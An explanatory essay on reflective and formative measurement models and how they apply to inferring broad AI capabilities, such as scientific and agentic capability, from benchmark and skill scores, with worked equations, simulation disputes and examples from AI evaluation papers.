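# Broad AI capabilities as formative combinations of reflectively measured skills

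## Two ways of linking a capability to its measurements

A broad AI capability, such as scientific or agentic capability, is an ability that people ascribe to an AI system based on many narrower test results. Nobody can observe the capability directly, so developers infer its level from the system's scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. This inference requires an assumption about how the capability relates to the scores, and the social sciences have two standard ones. Reflective measurement treats the capability as the cause of the scores, while formative measurement treats the scores, or the skills behind them, as what makes up or produces the capability.

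*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks for large language models and found that in 61.2% of them the benchmark's authors defined what they wanted to measure as a composite, and in 36.5% as a single whole. The paper's example of a single ability was finding a way across a two-dimensional map. Its example of an ability made of sub-abilities was "agentic capabilities", which draw on recognising user intent, alignment, and producing output in a required structure.

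The team searched 46,114 papers from six machine-learning and language-processing conferences by keyword, which left 2,189, and used GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, to narrow these to 522. Twenty-nine experts then read the 522, kept 445 and coded each against a common list of questions. Two people independently coded a sample of 46 papers, and their agreement, corrected for chance, averaged 0.524 on a scale where 1 is perfect. The exact split is therefore uncertain, though the gap between the two figures is wide. In the review, "composite" means only that a paper lists several parts, which is broader than the term's technical sense.

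Bean and colleagues recommend measuring each part of a composite ability separately. This is sensible advice, but it leaves open how to get from the separate scores to a claim about the whole ability.

### Constructs, items and indicators

Kearns (2026) notes in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* that most users care whether a system can do mathematics, not how it does on any particular mathematics benchmark. Mathematical ability is a construct, an attribute that researchers must infer from observations because nobody can observe it directly. An item is a single scored test question or task. An indicator is any observed score that researchers use to measure or make up a construct, whether from one item or a whole benchmark. A lower-level construct can also serve as an indicator of a higher-level one.

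A latent variable represents the construct mathematically. It has a value for every system (or person) but no column in the data. Kearns treats the capabilities of language models as latent variables and benchmark scores as their indicators. The equations that connect a latent variable to its indicators form a measurement model, which is distinct from the language model being tested.

### The reflective model

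Suppose someone owns several thermometers, none of them good, and writes down all their readings at different times and places. The readings rise and fall together because the temperature drives them all. This is the example that van der Maas, Kan and colleagues (2017), in *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence*, use for the reflective model. Factor analysis, a technique for finding a few underlying variables behind many correlated ones, would recover the temperature from the readings. For each indicator the equation is

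xᵢ = λᵢη + εᵢ

Here xᵢ is the reading of thermometer i and η is the latent variable, temperature. The loading λᵢ is how strongly η affects that reading. The error εᵢ covers everything else that affects it, such as a draught or a sticky needle. Bollen and Bauldry (2011), in *Three Cs in Measurement Models*, write the same equation with an added constant, and assume that the errors average zero and do not correlate with η. Researchers usually also assume that the errors do not correlate with one another.

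Those assumptions fix how the indicators must correlate. Put every variable on a standardised scale, with mean 0 and variance 1, so that the covariance of two indicators is also their correlation. Then

Cov(xᵢ, xⱼ) = Cov(λᵢη + εᵢ, λⱼη + εⱼ) = λᵢλⱼVar(η) = λᵢλⱼ

because every term that contains an error drops out. Two indicators with loadings of 0.8 and 0.7 have to correlate at 0.56.

The loadings can also be calculated from the correlations. If a third indicator has a loading of 0.6, the three correlations are 0.56, 0.48 and 0.42. A researcher who knows only these can take the square root of 0.56 × 0.48 / 0.42 = 0.64 to get the first loading, 0.8. With four indicators there are six correlations but only four loadings to account for them, so the model can now fail to fit the data. If r₁₂ is the correlation between indicators 1 and 2, and so on, then r₁₂r₃₄, r₁₃r₂₄ and r₁₄r₂₃ should be equal,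 apart from sampling error, because each is the product of the same four loadings.

A good fit on this check is what we would expect if the reflective model were true, but it does not establish that η exists or causes anything. Kruasom (2026), in *Reflective, formative, hybrid, and composite measurement models in social science research*, points out that indicators may correlate because they share a method or a style of wording, and that quite different causal structures can produce much the same correlations.

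### The formative model

Socioeconomic status works the other way round. People have high status because they have a good income, a long education, a respected occupation or some wealth. They do not first acquire the status and then, as a result of it, the degree. Antonoplis (2022), in *Studying Socioeconomic Status*, observes that graduating from college changes a person's status, while a change in status need not change every one of its indicators. The formative equation reverses the direction accordingly:

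η = γ₁x₁ + γ₂x₂ + … + γₙxₙ + ζ, or in short η = Σγᵢxᵢ + ζ

The weight γᵢ is how much indicator i counts toward the construct. The disturbance ζ is the part of η that the listed indicators do not account for.

The formative equation implies no rule about how its indicators correlate. They are inputs, and whatever produced a person's income and education lies outside the equation, whereas reflective indicators are outputs that correlate because of what produced them. *A formative measurement validation methodology for survey questionnaires* (Muñoz, 2025) therefore makes the covariance of any two formative indicators a free parameter, which can be positive, negative or zero. For example, ignoring ζ, the weighted sum of two standardised indicators with weights of 0.5 each has a variance of 0.5 + 0.5r, where r is their correlation. The variance is 0.78 if r is 0.56, 0.5 if r is zero, and 0.35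 if r is −0.3. The correlation affects how widely people spread out on η, but the equation holds in all three cases.

This freedom also means that correlations among the indicators cannot be used as evidence against a formative model or to estimate its weights. Kruasom explains that when the equation contains only inputs to η, the data may not determine a unique set of weights. The researcher then needs to either observe some effects of η as well or choose the weights by argument.

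*Indexing vs. Measuring*, a short note that also uses temperature and socioeconomic status as examples, proposes reserving "measure" for the reflective case and using "index" for the formative one. The proposal is a useful warning, but a construct's name does not determine whether it is reflective or formative. Kruasom grants that a theorist could defend a reflective model of socioeconomic status if they believed that an underlying social position gives rise to people's schooling, income and perceived standing. That theorist would have to explain how it does so. The choice of model depends on what the researcher takes the construct to be, which the researcher has to state before looking at the correlations.

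### Formative latent variables and composites

Set ζ to zero and the equation describes something of another kind, a composite:

c = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

The average of four benchmark scores is a composite, so the chosen indicators and weights fully determine its value. A formative latent variable also has a disturbance term, because the theorist thinks of it as existing apart from the listed indicators, and that list may be incomplete. Many authors call both "formative", and Bollen and Bauldry attribute a good deal of confusion in the literature to this.

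They draw two further contrasts. The indicators of a formative latent variable have to fit its definition, whereas an analyst may put almost anything into a composite; one of their examples combines age, sex and race only because all three are demographic. The weights also differ in meaning. For a latent variable, γᵢ is a claimed effect, and it should stay the same, apart from rescaling and sampling error, whichever consequence of η a researcher studies. The weights of a composite can change with the outcome. An analyst can make them all equal, or pick the ones that best predict one outcome and then pick new ones for the next.

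A composite without a disturbance term can still contain plenty of error. Kruasom notes that the sum is exact given its indicators and weights, but any unreliability in the indicators passes into it. For example, if two benchmark scores each come from thirty questions, their average can be calculated exactly but is still uncertain because the scores are.

### What happens when an indicator goes missing

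Removing one of ten equally good thermometers doesn't change the temperature and makes the estimate only slightly worse. If each thermometer has a loading of 0.7 and independent error, temperature accounts for 90.6% of the variance in the average of ten readings, 89.6% with nine, and 83% with five. Bollen and Bauldry therefore regard reflective indicators of similar quality as more or less interchangeable.

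Kearns's hope for AI evaluation rests on the same arithmetic. Individual mathematics benchmarks have wrong answer keys or questions that leaked into training data, but there are many benchmarks, and enough separate measurements should improve the estimate of mathematical ability. This reflective argument works if the scores on all the benchmarks are effects of one ability and the benchmarks' faults are largely unrelated. If the benchmarks test different parts of an ability, adding another one broadens the definition of what is being measured, and errors need not cancel.

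Removing education from socioeconomic status, by contrast, leaves a different quantity. Antonoplis illustrates this with the 2016 US presidential election, in which Americans with higher incomes were more likely to vote for Donald Trump and Americans with more education were more likely to vote for Hillary Clinton. A researcher who measures status by income and one who measures it by education will therefore report opposite effects of "socioeconomic status" on the vote, even if both calculate correctly. Antonoplis also reviewed 152 psychology articles and counted 147 different procedures for measuring status. About four in five articles gave no theoretical definition of it.

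Bollen and Bauldry warn that if the construct is a formative latent variable, leaving out one cause can also bias the estimated weights of the other causes it correlates with.

Researchers make mistakes when they apply the practices of one model to the other. People who build reflective tests routinely delete indicators that correlate weakly with the rest. When the indicators are actually parts of the construct, this produces what Kruasom calls construct drift: the researcher reports a reliable scale under the original name, but the scale measures a much narrower construct than the one defined. A benchmark designer who drops a test from a suite because it disagrees with the others runs the same risk.

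### Scientific capability as an example

Suppose we claim that a system has strong scientific capability, and that this capability consists of four skills: literature use, data analysis, coding and experimental design. Each skill is a narrow ability measured by its own set of items.

Real test suites look fairly similar. *AstaBench* (Bragg, D'Arcy et al., 2025) tests AI agents on scientific research with more than 2,400 problems from 11 benchmarks, in four categories: literature understanding, code and execution, data analysis, and end-to-end discovery. In one kind of literature item, the agent must find papers that match a difficult search query. In some coding items, it must set up and run a machine-learning experiment from a published paper, and in the data-analysis items it must find and verify hypotheses in given datasets. Experimental design has no category of its own but comes up in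 the end-to-end tasks, where the agent takes a project from an idea to a written report. A low score on those tasks therefore does not by itself show that the design was at fault. The four-skill example avoids this ambiguity by testing experimental design with separate items.

The items that test one skill are like the thermometers. A system that gets better at data analysis should do better on most data-analysis items, and a tester could replace fifty of them with fifty similar ones. This assumption can fail even for narrow tests. For example, GSM8K is a benchmark of grade-school word problems, and Bean and colleagues note that its creators attribute the problems' difficulty to both reading comprehension and logical reasoning.

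The four skills are more like income and education. A system that could search the literature, write code and analyse data but not design an experiment would be a capable research assistant, and it would be odd to drop design from the definition because the other three skills correlated better without it. So the two measurement models can be stacked, with a reflective model linking each skill to its items and a formative model linking the skills to the broad capability. The broad capability might then be a composite, which is only the weighted sum of the four skill scores. Or it might be a latent variable with a disturbance, which should then represent something that none of the four sets of items tests, such as the ability to pick a question worth asking.

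## Four ways to build a two-level construct

Anyone who measures a broad capability through skills has to choose between the reflective and the formative model twice, once for how the items relate to the skills and once for how the skills relate to the capability. The two choices are independent, so there are four combinations. Jarvis, MacKenzie and Podsakoff (2003), in *A Critical Review of Construct Indicators and Measurement Model Misspecification*, numbered them Types I to IV, and researchers in management and information systems still use the numbers. Each type's name gives the lower level first, so in Type II, reflective-formative, the items reflect the skills and the skills form the broad capability.

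In all the equations below, η₁ to η₄ are the skills of literature use, data analysis, coding and experimental design. The score on item k of skill j is xⱼₖ, and scientific capability is ξ (the Greek letter xi). Loadings are λ and weights are γ, with two subscripts for an item and one for a skill.

### Type I: reflective items, reflective capability

xⱼₖ = λⱼₖηⱼ + εⱼₖ

ηⱼ = λⱼξ + uⱼ

In a diagram of this type, four arrows run down from scientific capability to the skills, and more arrows run down from each skill to its items. The term uⱼ is the part of skill j that is specific to it. A researcher who draws the example this way claims that a system has a single scientific ability, and that systems good at coding tend to be good at literature use because both skills depend on this ability.

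The claim implies a pattern of correlations among items and skills. Suppose every item has a loading of 0.8 on its skill and every skill has a loading of 0.7 on the capability, with all variables standardised. Two coding items then correlate at 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, and any two skills correlate at 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49. A coding item and a literature item correlate at 0.8 × 0.49 × 0.8 = 0.31. With four skills, the upper level can fail to fit the data, just as a set of four items can.

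### Type II: reflective items, formative capability

xⱼₖ = λⱼₖηⱼ + εⱼₖ

ξ = γ₁η₁ + γ₂η₂ + γ₃η₃ + γ₄η₄ + ζ

In a Type II model, arrows run from each skill down to its items and up to the capability. Under this model, each skill is one real ability, and scientific capability is what the four skills amount to or produce together. Two coding items must still correlate at 0.64. A coding item and a literature item correlate at 0.64r, where r is the correlation between the two skills and can take any value. If coding and literature use were uncorrelated across systems, that would be evidence against a Type I model but not against a Type II model.

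### Type III: formative items, reflective capability

ηⱼ = γⱼ₁xⱼ₁ + γⱼ₂xⱼ₂ + … + ζⱼ

ηⱼ = λⱼξ + uⱼ

In this version, arrows point to the skills from both the items and the capability. Data analysis, for example, might consist of cleaning a dataset, choosing a test, fitting a model and plotting the result, with one item for each. A general scientific ability would drive data analysis and the other three skills.

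Type III is the hardest of the four to interpret because each skill has two equations. If data analysis consists only of its item scores, so that ζⱼ is zero, a change in scientific ability can affect it only by changing those scores. The ability is then a cause of the items, and the diagram is missing that arrow. If ζⱼ is not zero, the ability could act on the part of the skill that no item covers. A researcher who proposes Type III should say which case they mean.

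### Type IV: formative items, formative capability

ηⱼ = γⱼ₁xⱼ₁ + γⱼ₂xⱼ₂ + … + ζⱼ

ξ = γ₁η₁ + γ₂η₂ + γ₃η₃ + γ₄η₄ + ζ

All the arrows run upward, from the items to the construct. The items are roughly a list of the tasks a working scientist has to do, grouped under four headings, and in this model they need not correlate.

If the disturbances are all zero, the headings only set the weights. Substituting the first equation into the second gives each item a total weight of γⱼγⱼₖ. Suppose each skill counts for a quarter of the total and the items within a skill count equally. With five coding items and ten literature items, each coding item has a weight of 0.05 and each literature item 0.025. A designer who moves a task from one heading to another therefore changes its weight.

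### Comparing the types

The upper levels differ most plainly in what happens when training improves a system's coding and nothing else.

| Type | Items and skills | Skills and capability | What has to correlate | If only coding improves |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| I | Skill causes item scores | Capability causes skills | Items within a skill; the skills | Capability stays the same |
| II | Skill causes item scores | Skills form capability | Items within a skill | Capability rises by coding's weight |
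| III | Items form skill | Capability causes skills | The skills | Capability stays the same |
| IV | Items form skill | Skills form capability | Nothing | Capability rises by coding's weight |

Under Type I, a tester who saw only the better coding scores would still raise their estimate of the system's scientific capability somewhat, because coding is evidence of it. The higher estimate would be wrong here, because the improvement came through u₃, the part of coding unrelated to general scientific ability.

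Researchers can disagree about the upper level while using the same dimensions. Chang, Franke and Lee (2016), in *Comparing reflective and formative measures*, give the example of market orientation, roughly how closely a company attends to its customers and competitors. One team treated three dimensions as reflections of an overall orientation. Another preferred a formative model, but accepted that the reflective one fits when market orientation means a company's culture and the formative one fits when it means behaviour. "Scientific capability" is similarly ambiguous, since it can mean an underlying ability or the range of scientific work a system can do. The next section gives criteria for choosing between such readings.

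### How often researchers choose the wrong model

*Confusing Reflective & Formative Scales*, Jarvis's blog post about the 2003 paper, says that the three authors reviewed all 1,192 latent variables with more than one item published in four leading marketing journals between 1977 and 2000. They judged almost 30% of them misspecified, meaning that the researchers had used the wrong measurement model. In the vast majority of these cases, the researchers had defined a formative construct but analysed it as a reflective one.

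Some of the formative constructs Jarvis describes would be very odd as reflective ones. For example, a survey might ask customers how often an insurance agent contacted them to sell more of their current policy, to describe new types of policy, or to persuade them to keep what they had. An agent who does one of these is unlikely to do the others, so the items may well correlate negatively, even though they all count toward the amount of sales contact. Internal consistency, the degree to which items agree with one another, therefore doesn't indicate how good the measure is. Jarvis notes that researchers can still check reliability by giving the same items twice and comparing the answers.

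Estimates for other fields are similar or higher. Chang and colleagues cite estimates of 31% for information systems and 69% for research on business strategy. The strategy figure comes from a 2006 review in which Podsakoff, Shen and Podsakoff assessed 257 constructs.

These percentages depend on how the reviewers interpreted each construct. According to Jarvis, the original researchers had contradicted their own definitions. Chang and colleagues say the reviewers overruled researchers who had conceived of their constructs as reflective and had analysed them successfully that way. Both probably happened, and we cannot tell from the totals how often each did. The direction of the error is more informative than its exact rate, because researchers seem to use the reflective model by default, even when they describe a construct as a list of parts.

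### What a reversed arrow does to an estimate

The 2003 paper also included a Monte Carlo simulation, in which researchers invent a population with known effects, draw many random samples from it and check whether a statistical model recovers those effects. Aguirre-Urreta and Marakas describe the simulation in *Revisiting Bias Due to Construct Misspecification*. In one design, a formative construct had four indicators, each with a variance of 1 and a weight of 1, and a disturbance with a variance of 0.5. The formative construct affected two other constructs with a strength of 0.3, and one of those affected two more with a strength of 0.6. The indicators correlated at 0.1, 0.4 or 0.7, depending on the version. In another design, something else affected the formative construct.

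Jarvis and colleagues compared the correct model with one that treated the formative construct as reflective. They concluded that misspecifying even one construct could have "very serious consequences" for a study's theoretical conclusions (quoted in *Design Effects on Findings in Simulations Comparing Formative and Reflective Measurement Specifications*).

The same three researchers reported further simulations in 2005, in *The problem of measurement model misspecification in behavioral and organizational research*. Chang and colleagues quote the main result: the wrong model inflated effects by as much as 400% or deflated them by as much as 80%. A true effect of 0.3 could thus come out as 1.5 or as 0.06. These effects are unstandardised, meaning they are measured in the variables' own units. The three researchers also warned that many common indices of model fit had a substantial chance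 of failing to detect that the model was wrong.

It is possible to produce an error of this size by hand. Suppose scientific capability really is formative, and is the sum of the four skills plus a disturbance:

ξ = η₁ + η₂ + η₃ + η₄ + ζ

Each skill has a variance of 1, every pair of skills correlates at 0.4, and ζ has a variance of 0.5. Capability improves the quality of the research a system produces, y, by 0.3 per unit, so y = 0.3ξ + e, where e has a variance of 0.5. These are the numbers from one version of the 2003 simulation, with the skills in place of the observed indicators and an outcome that the analyst can observe without error. The covariance of any one skill with the outcome is

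Cov(ηⱼ, y) = 0.3 × Cov(ηⱼ, ξ) = 0.3 × (1 + 3 × 0.4) = 0.66

Now an analyst reverses the arrows. They assume that one ability, f, drives all four skills, ηⱼ = f + uⱼ, and also affects the outcome, y = bf + e′. Setting a loading to 1 is a common way of giving a latent variable a unit, and here the other three loadings come out at 1 as well because the skills are all alike. Since f is the only thing the skills share, its variance has to equal their covariance, 0.4. The covariance of a skill with the outcome is then 0.4b, and so

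b = 0.66 / 0.4 = 1.65

The analyst reports an effect of 1.65 when the true effect is 0.3, an inflation of 450%. The reversed model also reproduces every variance and covariance in the data exactly, so no fit index could show that it is wrong.

Most of this inflation is only a change of units. A one-unit increase in f raises every skill by one unit, which adds four units to ξ, and four units of ξ improve the outcome by 1.2. The remaining gap, between 1.2 and 1.65, is a real error. The analyst has assumed that whatever is specific to a single skill doesn't affect the outcome, and so attributes the whole association to f. On a standardised scale, the effect is 0.79 in the true model and 0.90 in the reversed one. The analyst would believe that capability accounts for 81% of the variance in research quality, when it accounts for 63%.

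An estimated effect on the capability can shrink in a similar way. If extra training raises each skill by 0.2, it raises ξ by 0.8 but raises f, which has the units of a single skill, by only 0.2. The analyst's estimate is then 75% too low.

A developer who relied on the reversed model would also wrongly conclude that improving coding alone would not improve research quality, because that model has no arrow from u₃ to the outcome. In the invented population, each extra unit of coding improves research quality by 0.3.

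### The dispute over the simulations

In 2012 Aguirre-Urreta and Marakas argued that most of the reported bias came from the choice of units. They generated a dataset of 100,000 observations and fitted the correct model to it 18 times, changing only the arbitrary constraints that set the units of the two latent variables. The unstandardised estimate of the effect ranged from 0.220 to 4.218, while the model's fit never changed and the standardised effect was always 0.630. An unstandardised estimate that is several times too large may therefore not indicate a misspecified model.

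Aguirre-Urreta and Marakas also questioned how realistic the 2003 data were. They recalculated how much of the variance in the items was error, and the averages for the different constructs ranged from about 15% to 75%. Jarvis and colleagues had wanted an overall average of 32%, as in published marketing studies.

In *The Critical Importance of Construct Measurement Specification*, Petter, Rai and Straub (2012) defended similar simulations that they had published. They replied that standardising reduces the bias but does not remove it, as in the example above. They added that standardised effects are awkward to compare across groups because they depend partly on how widely people vary within a sample. They accepted that the wrong model did not create an effect when they set the true effect to exactly zero. This also follows from the arithmetic, because if capability has no effect on the outcome,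 the covariance of 0.66 becomes zero and so does b.

Their main argument, though, was that reversing the arrows replaces the construct with a different one, whether or not the estimates change. A reflective model captures what the indicators have in common, while a formative model captures what each one adds. The argument seems right to me as a matter of logic, and it does not depend on the choice of units.

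Chang and colleagues objected that the formative model was true by construction in all the earlier simulations, so they simulated populations that both models fitted equally well. In those populations, the reflective model gave less biased estimates and was more likely to detect a real effect, while the formative model could be considerably biased in small samples with badly chosen units. These results are a good reason to distrust the 400% figure as a general estimate of the damage. They do not help an analyst choose the direction of the arrows, because data that fit both models equally well cannot show whether improving coding alone would improve the research.

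The simulations matter for AI evaluation when someone estimates how a capability affects an outcome such as productivity, or how a factor such as training compute affects the capability. A leaderboard that only reports an average involves no such estimate, so the simulations don't apply to it.

### Other names for the same structures

In *Conceptualizing models using multidimensional constructs*, Polites, Roberts and Thatcher (2012) found that researchers used many different terms for the same structure and showed no sign of agreeing on one set. Two older vocabularies are still common. Both describe how a construct relates to its dimensions, which are the four skills in the scientific example.

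*Toward a taxonomy of multidimensional constructs* (Law, Wong and Mobley, 1998) distinguishes three models. In the latent model, the construct exists at a deeper level than its dimensions. In the aggregate model, it is an algebraic function of them. In the profile model, it consists of different profiles of characteristics on the dimensions. *Multidimensional constructs in organizational behavior research* (Edwards, 2001) uses "superordinate" for a construct reflected in its dimensions and "aggregate" for one formed by combining them.

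"Latent model" and "superordinate construct" correspond to a reflective upper level, and "aggregate" corresponds roughly to a formative one. Neither set of terms specifies how the items relate to the skills, so a superordinate construct could be Type I or Type III, and an aggregate construct could be Type II or Type IV. A reader told that scientific capability is an aggregate construct knows that it is built from skills, but not whether a tester could swap one data-analysis item for another.

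The aggregate model of Law and colleagues also differs from the formative equation. Its algebraic function need not be a weighted sum. It could be the product of the four skills, or the lowest of them if a scientist is only as good as their weakest skill. But the function has no disturbance term, because the skills completely determine its value.

### What Type II leaves open

The label "Type II" does not specify whether the construct has a disturbance, which is a serious omission for a broad capability. van Riel, Henseler and colleagues (2017) divide formative measurement into two kinds in *Estimating hierarchical constructs using consistent partial least squares*. In causal-formative measurement, the indicators cause the construct, as losing a job may cause depression. In composite measurement, the indicators are the parts that make up the construct, as brand associations make up a brand's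 image.

A "composite of common factors" is their term for a composite whose parts are reflectively measured constructs. A common factor is the latent variable in a reflective model. Their examples include service quality and perceived risk, and they describe this as the most frequent kind of second-order construct in the social sciences. Every composite of common factors is Type II, but a Type II construct can also be a formative latent variable, whose equation includes the disturbance ζ.

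If scientific capability is a composite, measuring all four skills without error gives its exact value, and two systems with identical skills have identical scientific capability by definition. If it is a formative latent variable, two systems with identical skills can still differ in capability because of the disturbance. In the worked example, the disturbance accounts for 0.5 of a total variance of 9.3, so about 5% of the variation in capability would remain unexplained even if the skills were measured perfectly.

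People who disagree about whether coding should count for 20% or 40% of a composite might settle it by asking what the score is for. If the construct is instead a formative latent variable, they need evidence from its effects.

An author's terminology doesn't reliably show whether a construct has a disturbance term (ζ). Jarvis notes that people often call formative constructs "composite" latent variables, but the formative construct in the 2003 simulation had a disturbance, so it was not a composite in the strict sense. A reader therefore has to look for ζ in the equation or, if there is no equation, for any suggestion that the capability includes something the skills leave out.

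### Profiles without a second-order construct

The profile model matches none of the four types because it has no single quantity above the dimensions. If a researcher rates each of the four skills as high or low, there are 2⁴ = 16 possible combinations. The researcher might name a few of them, such as "research assistant" for systems that are strong in every skill except experimental design. A simpler profile lists the four skill scores without names or cut-offs.

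Either way, the lower level stays reflective, because each skill score still depends on a set of items that measure the same skill. The upper level no longer has an equation, so it has no weights, no disturbance term and no arrows whose direction must be decided.

Suppose system A scores 90 on literature use, data analysis and coding but 30 on experimental design, and system B scores 75 on all four. Both average 75, so a composite with equal weights cannot distinguish them, while the profile shows that A is a poor choice for designing experiments. But the profile does not rank the two systems, because A is better at three of the skills and B is better at the fourth. Anyone who wants to rank them has to decide how much experimental design matters, which means choosing weights.

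Some comparisons don't require that decision. If system C scores 95, 92, 90 and 40, it matches or beats A on every skill, so any weighted sum with positive weights puts C ahead of A.

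## Parts, causes and requirements of a broad capability

"Scientific capability" can mean either an underlying ability or the range of scientific work a system can do, so a developer has to choose one meaning before choosing a measurement model. Jarvis and colleagues give four criteria for deciding which model a definition implies: the direction of causation between the construct and its indicators, whether the indicators are interchangeable, whether they have to correlate, and whether they share the same causes and consequences. A developer has to apply the criteria twice to a two-level construct, once to the items and once to the skills, because the answers at one level do not determine the answers at the other.

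A second example is agentic capability, the ability to pursue a goal over many steps with little supervision. Suppose it consists of planning, using tools, recovering from errors, and keeping track of what has been done and how the environment has changed. Developers use similar lists. *Skill2Env* (2026), a method for generating practice environments for agents, lists five demands: understanding the environment, planning, applying the instructions for a tool or procedure, staying consistent over long tasks, and recovering from errors.

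### From items to skills

If error recovery is a single skill, causation runs from the skill to the items that test it. Three such items might involve a script that crashes because a file is missing, a web form that rejects a date, and a database query that times out. A system's level of error-recovery skill helps to explain its results on all three. Teaching the system the right date format would help it pass the web form item without changing its level of that skill.

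A tester could replace these items with three other failures, as long as the agent still had to notice the error, find the cause and resume the task. The items should also correlate with one another across many systems. Kearns adds that measures of one construct should correlate more with one another than with measures of other constructs. If error-recovery items correlated as strongly with planning items as with one another, the scores would not support treating error recovery as a separate skill.

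The criterion of shared causes and consequences is the hardest to meet at this level. Practice on failed runs should improve results on all three items, and all three should predict the same outcome, such as how often an agent gets stuck. If the practice helped only with crashing scripts, the items would be measuring more than one skill.

Literature use, one of the four scientific skills, may fail this criterion. Some items require a system to find papers, and others might require it to judge whether a paper's evidence supports its conclusion. A better search index would help only with the first kind. A tester who cares about both should probably treat them as two skills. Data analysis seems more likely to meet the criterion, at least if all its items involve finding and checking patterns in a dataset.

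### From skills to the broad capability

Agentic capability can cause planning and tool use only if it is separate from them. One theorist could say that training produces a general ability to pursue goals, which then shows in all four skills. Another could say that "agentic capability" is just a name for having those skills. *Confirmatory Composite Analysis* makes a related distinction between abilities and attitudes, which researchers often assume exist whether or not anyone studies them, and design concepts, which people create for a purpose. A list of demands that engineers use to generate practice environments looks more like a design concept.

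If the capability means the range of work an agent can do, the skills are not interchangeable, because extra items on planning cannot measure error recovery. Jarvis describes formative measures as a census of the parts. The skills also do not have to correlate. An agent might use tools well but lose track of its own actions, and that unevenness would not mean the concept was confused.

The result on the last criterion is mixed. Practice with software interfaces should mainly help tool use, and a larger memory should mainly help with keeping track of state, but more training compute might improve all four skills at once. Bollen and Bauldry use the term covariate for a variable that is not a measure of a construct but is associated with both the construct and its indicators. In their model of how healthy people think they are, age is a covariate. Training compute could also be a covariate,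 and could improve the four skills together even if its effect did not pass through a general agentic ability.

According to Jarvis, when the criteria conflict, it is usually because the researcher has not defined the construct well enough. Agentic capability can be read in the same two ways as market orientation. Its upper level needs to be reflective if it means a general ability to pursue goals, and formative if it means a range of agentic work.

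Jarvis also holds that the choice of model should never be an empirical question. That is true of what a developer means by a term, but whether a general ability to pursue goals exists is partly an empirical question. When several models fit the same data, Kruasom recommends looking for evidence from experiments or the order of events. An experiment that improves one skill and leaves the others unchanged would provide such evidence.

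### Part, cause and requirement

People who agree that agentic capability is "made up of" four skills may still disagree about what that means, because the phrase can refer to three different relations.

A skill is a part of the capability if the definition includes it. With planning p, tool use t, error recovery r and state tracking s, the definition might be

c = w₁p + w₂t + w₃r + w₄s

The developer makes this equation true by choosing it as a definition, so no experiment can refute it. Critics can still object that the definition leaves something out or serves no purpose.

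A whole task has a realistic goal, such as fixing a bug in a large program, and usually draws on several skills. A skill is a cause of success if improving it, with the other skills unchanged, makes a system succeed on more whole tasks, which may not be true of every skill.

A skill is a requirement if systems without it do not succeed, except by luck. Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, describe a model from educational testing that expresses this idea, the cognitive diagnostic model. In one version, a test-taker needs every skill on an item's list:

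P(success) = 1 − s, with all the required skills

P(success) = g, with any of them missing

Here s is the probability of a slip and g is the probability of a lucky guess. If s is 0.1 and g is 0.05, an agent with all four skills completes 90% of the tasks, and an agent that lacks one or more of them completes 5%. Jo and Wilson also describe a version in which any one of the listed skills is enough.

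A skill that is a part, a cause or a requirement of a broad capability is often not all three. Literature use can be part of scientific capability by definition but make no difference in a project that supplies all the relevant papers. A good memory can help an agent through a long task without being required, because the agent could reread its files instead. Understanding written instructions is required for almost any task, but if all the systems being compared already understand them, further improvement has no effect.

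Only the relation of part to whole makes the upper level a composite. A causal claim about whole tasks calls for another equation,

y = β₁p + β₂t + β₃r + β₄s + e

where y is the observed success rate and e is whatever the skills do not explain. The developer chooses the weights w, whereas the data determine the effects β, and the two need not agree. A developer might give every skill a quarter of the composite and then discover that error recovery has three times the effect of planning.

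Skills may also form networks like those Jo and Wilson describe, in which mastering one skill depends on mastering another. For example, *Defining AI Agents* (2026) arranges agentic capabilities in levels, with tool use at level 1 and planning at level 2. If planning required tool use, no system could be good at planning and bad at using tools. A model with no tools can still write a sensible plan, but the level 2 description also includes carrying out plans, which usually takes tools. Part of the ordering therefore follows from how level 2 is defined.

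### When training raises one skill

Suppose training raises an agent's planning score from 60 to 80 and changes nothing else. An equally weighted composite of four skills then rises by 20 / 4 = 5 points, which can be calculated without running a whole task. The success rate on whole tasks might rise by much more, or not at all. If most of the tasks also require error recovery and the agent lacks it, the agent will mostly fail the same tasks despite its better plans. The five-point rise is correct for the composite, but it may be a poor forecast of how many more tasks the agent will complete.

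*Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) reports an experiment on how narrow skills affect a combined one. Some models first trained separately on two narrow skills, reasoning from memory and reasoning from information in the prompt. Others trained from the start on composite problems that needed both. Both groups received the same number of examples, matched for number of reasoning steps. All the models then went through reinforcement learning, or training by reward, on a reserved set of about 90,000 composite problems.

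The models that had started with the narrow skills did better at every amount of initial training data. This is good evidence that learning those skills first caused the improvement, because the researchers changed the training but kept the amount and difficulty of the material the same. In a related test, models with the narrow skills still needed practice to combine them, but less than 10% of the composite data was enough. The comparison does not by itself show that the narrow skills are required, since models can still learn by another route, even if less efficiently.

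### Equal totals and opposite profiles

Agent D scores 90 on planning and tool use and 50 on error recovery and state tracking. Agent E scores 50 on the first two and 90 on the last two. Both average 70, so an equally weighted composite gives them the same score.

If each score is the probability that the skill works when a task calls for it, and these probabilities are independent, then D succeeds on 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of short tasks that need only planning and tool use, while E succeeds on 0.5 × 0.5 = 25%. On tasks that need all four skills, both succeed about 20% of the time. A third agent with 70 on every skill also averages 70, but it succeeds on 0.7⁴ = 24% of those tasks, because equal scores have a higher product than unequal scores with the same total.

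Something similar seems to happen in scientific work. *Evaluating Large Language Models in Scientific Discovery* (2025) tested leading models on separate questions and on whole projects that required them to propose hypotheses, run simulations or experiments, and interpret the results. The best model varied from one project to another, so a single ranking by scientific capability would have been a poor guide to which model to use.

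### Success without the skill

A skill is not required for a capability if systems without the skill succeed more often than luck would allow. The same scientific tests may provide an example. Some models showed promise on projects despite low scores on questions about the scenarios that made up those projects. The researchers attribute this to guided exploration and serendipity. If the questions measured the relevant skills well, the projects did not require those skills, though the skills may have helped. But the questions may have measured the skills badly. While working on a project, the models may have been able to use knowledge that they failed to produce when answering questions.

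A tool can also replace a skill. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026) describes results from TravelPlanner, a benchmark in which agents plan multi-day trips under many constraints. GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, produced an acceptable plan only 0.6% of the time, although it met individual constraints far more often. Later reasoning models reached about 10%. When researchers added external programs to check and criticise the plans, the best combination reached about 65%.

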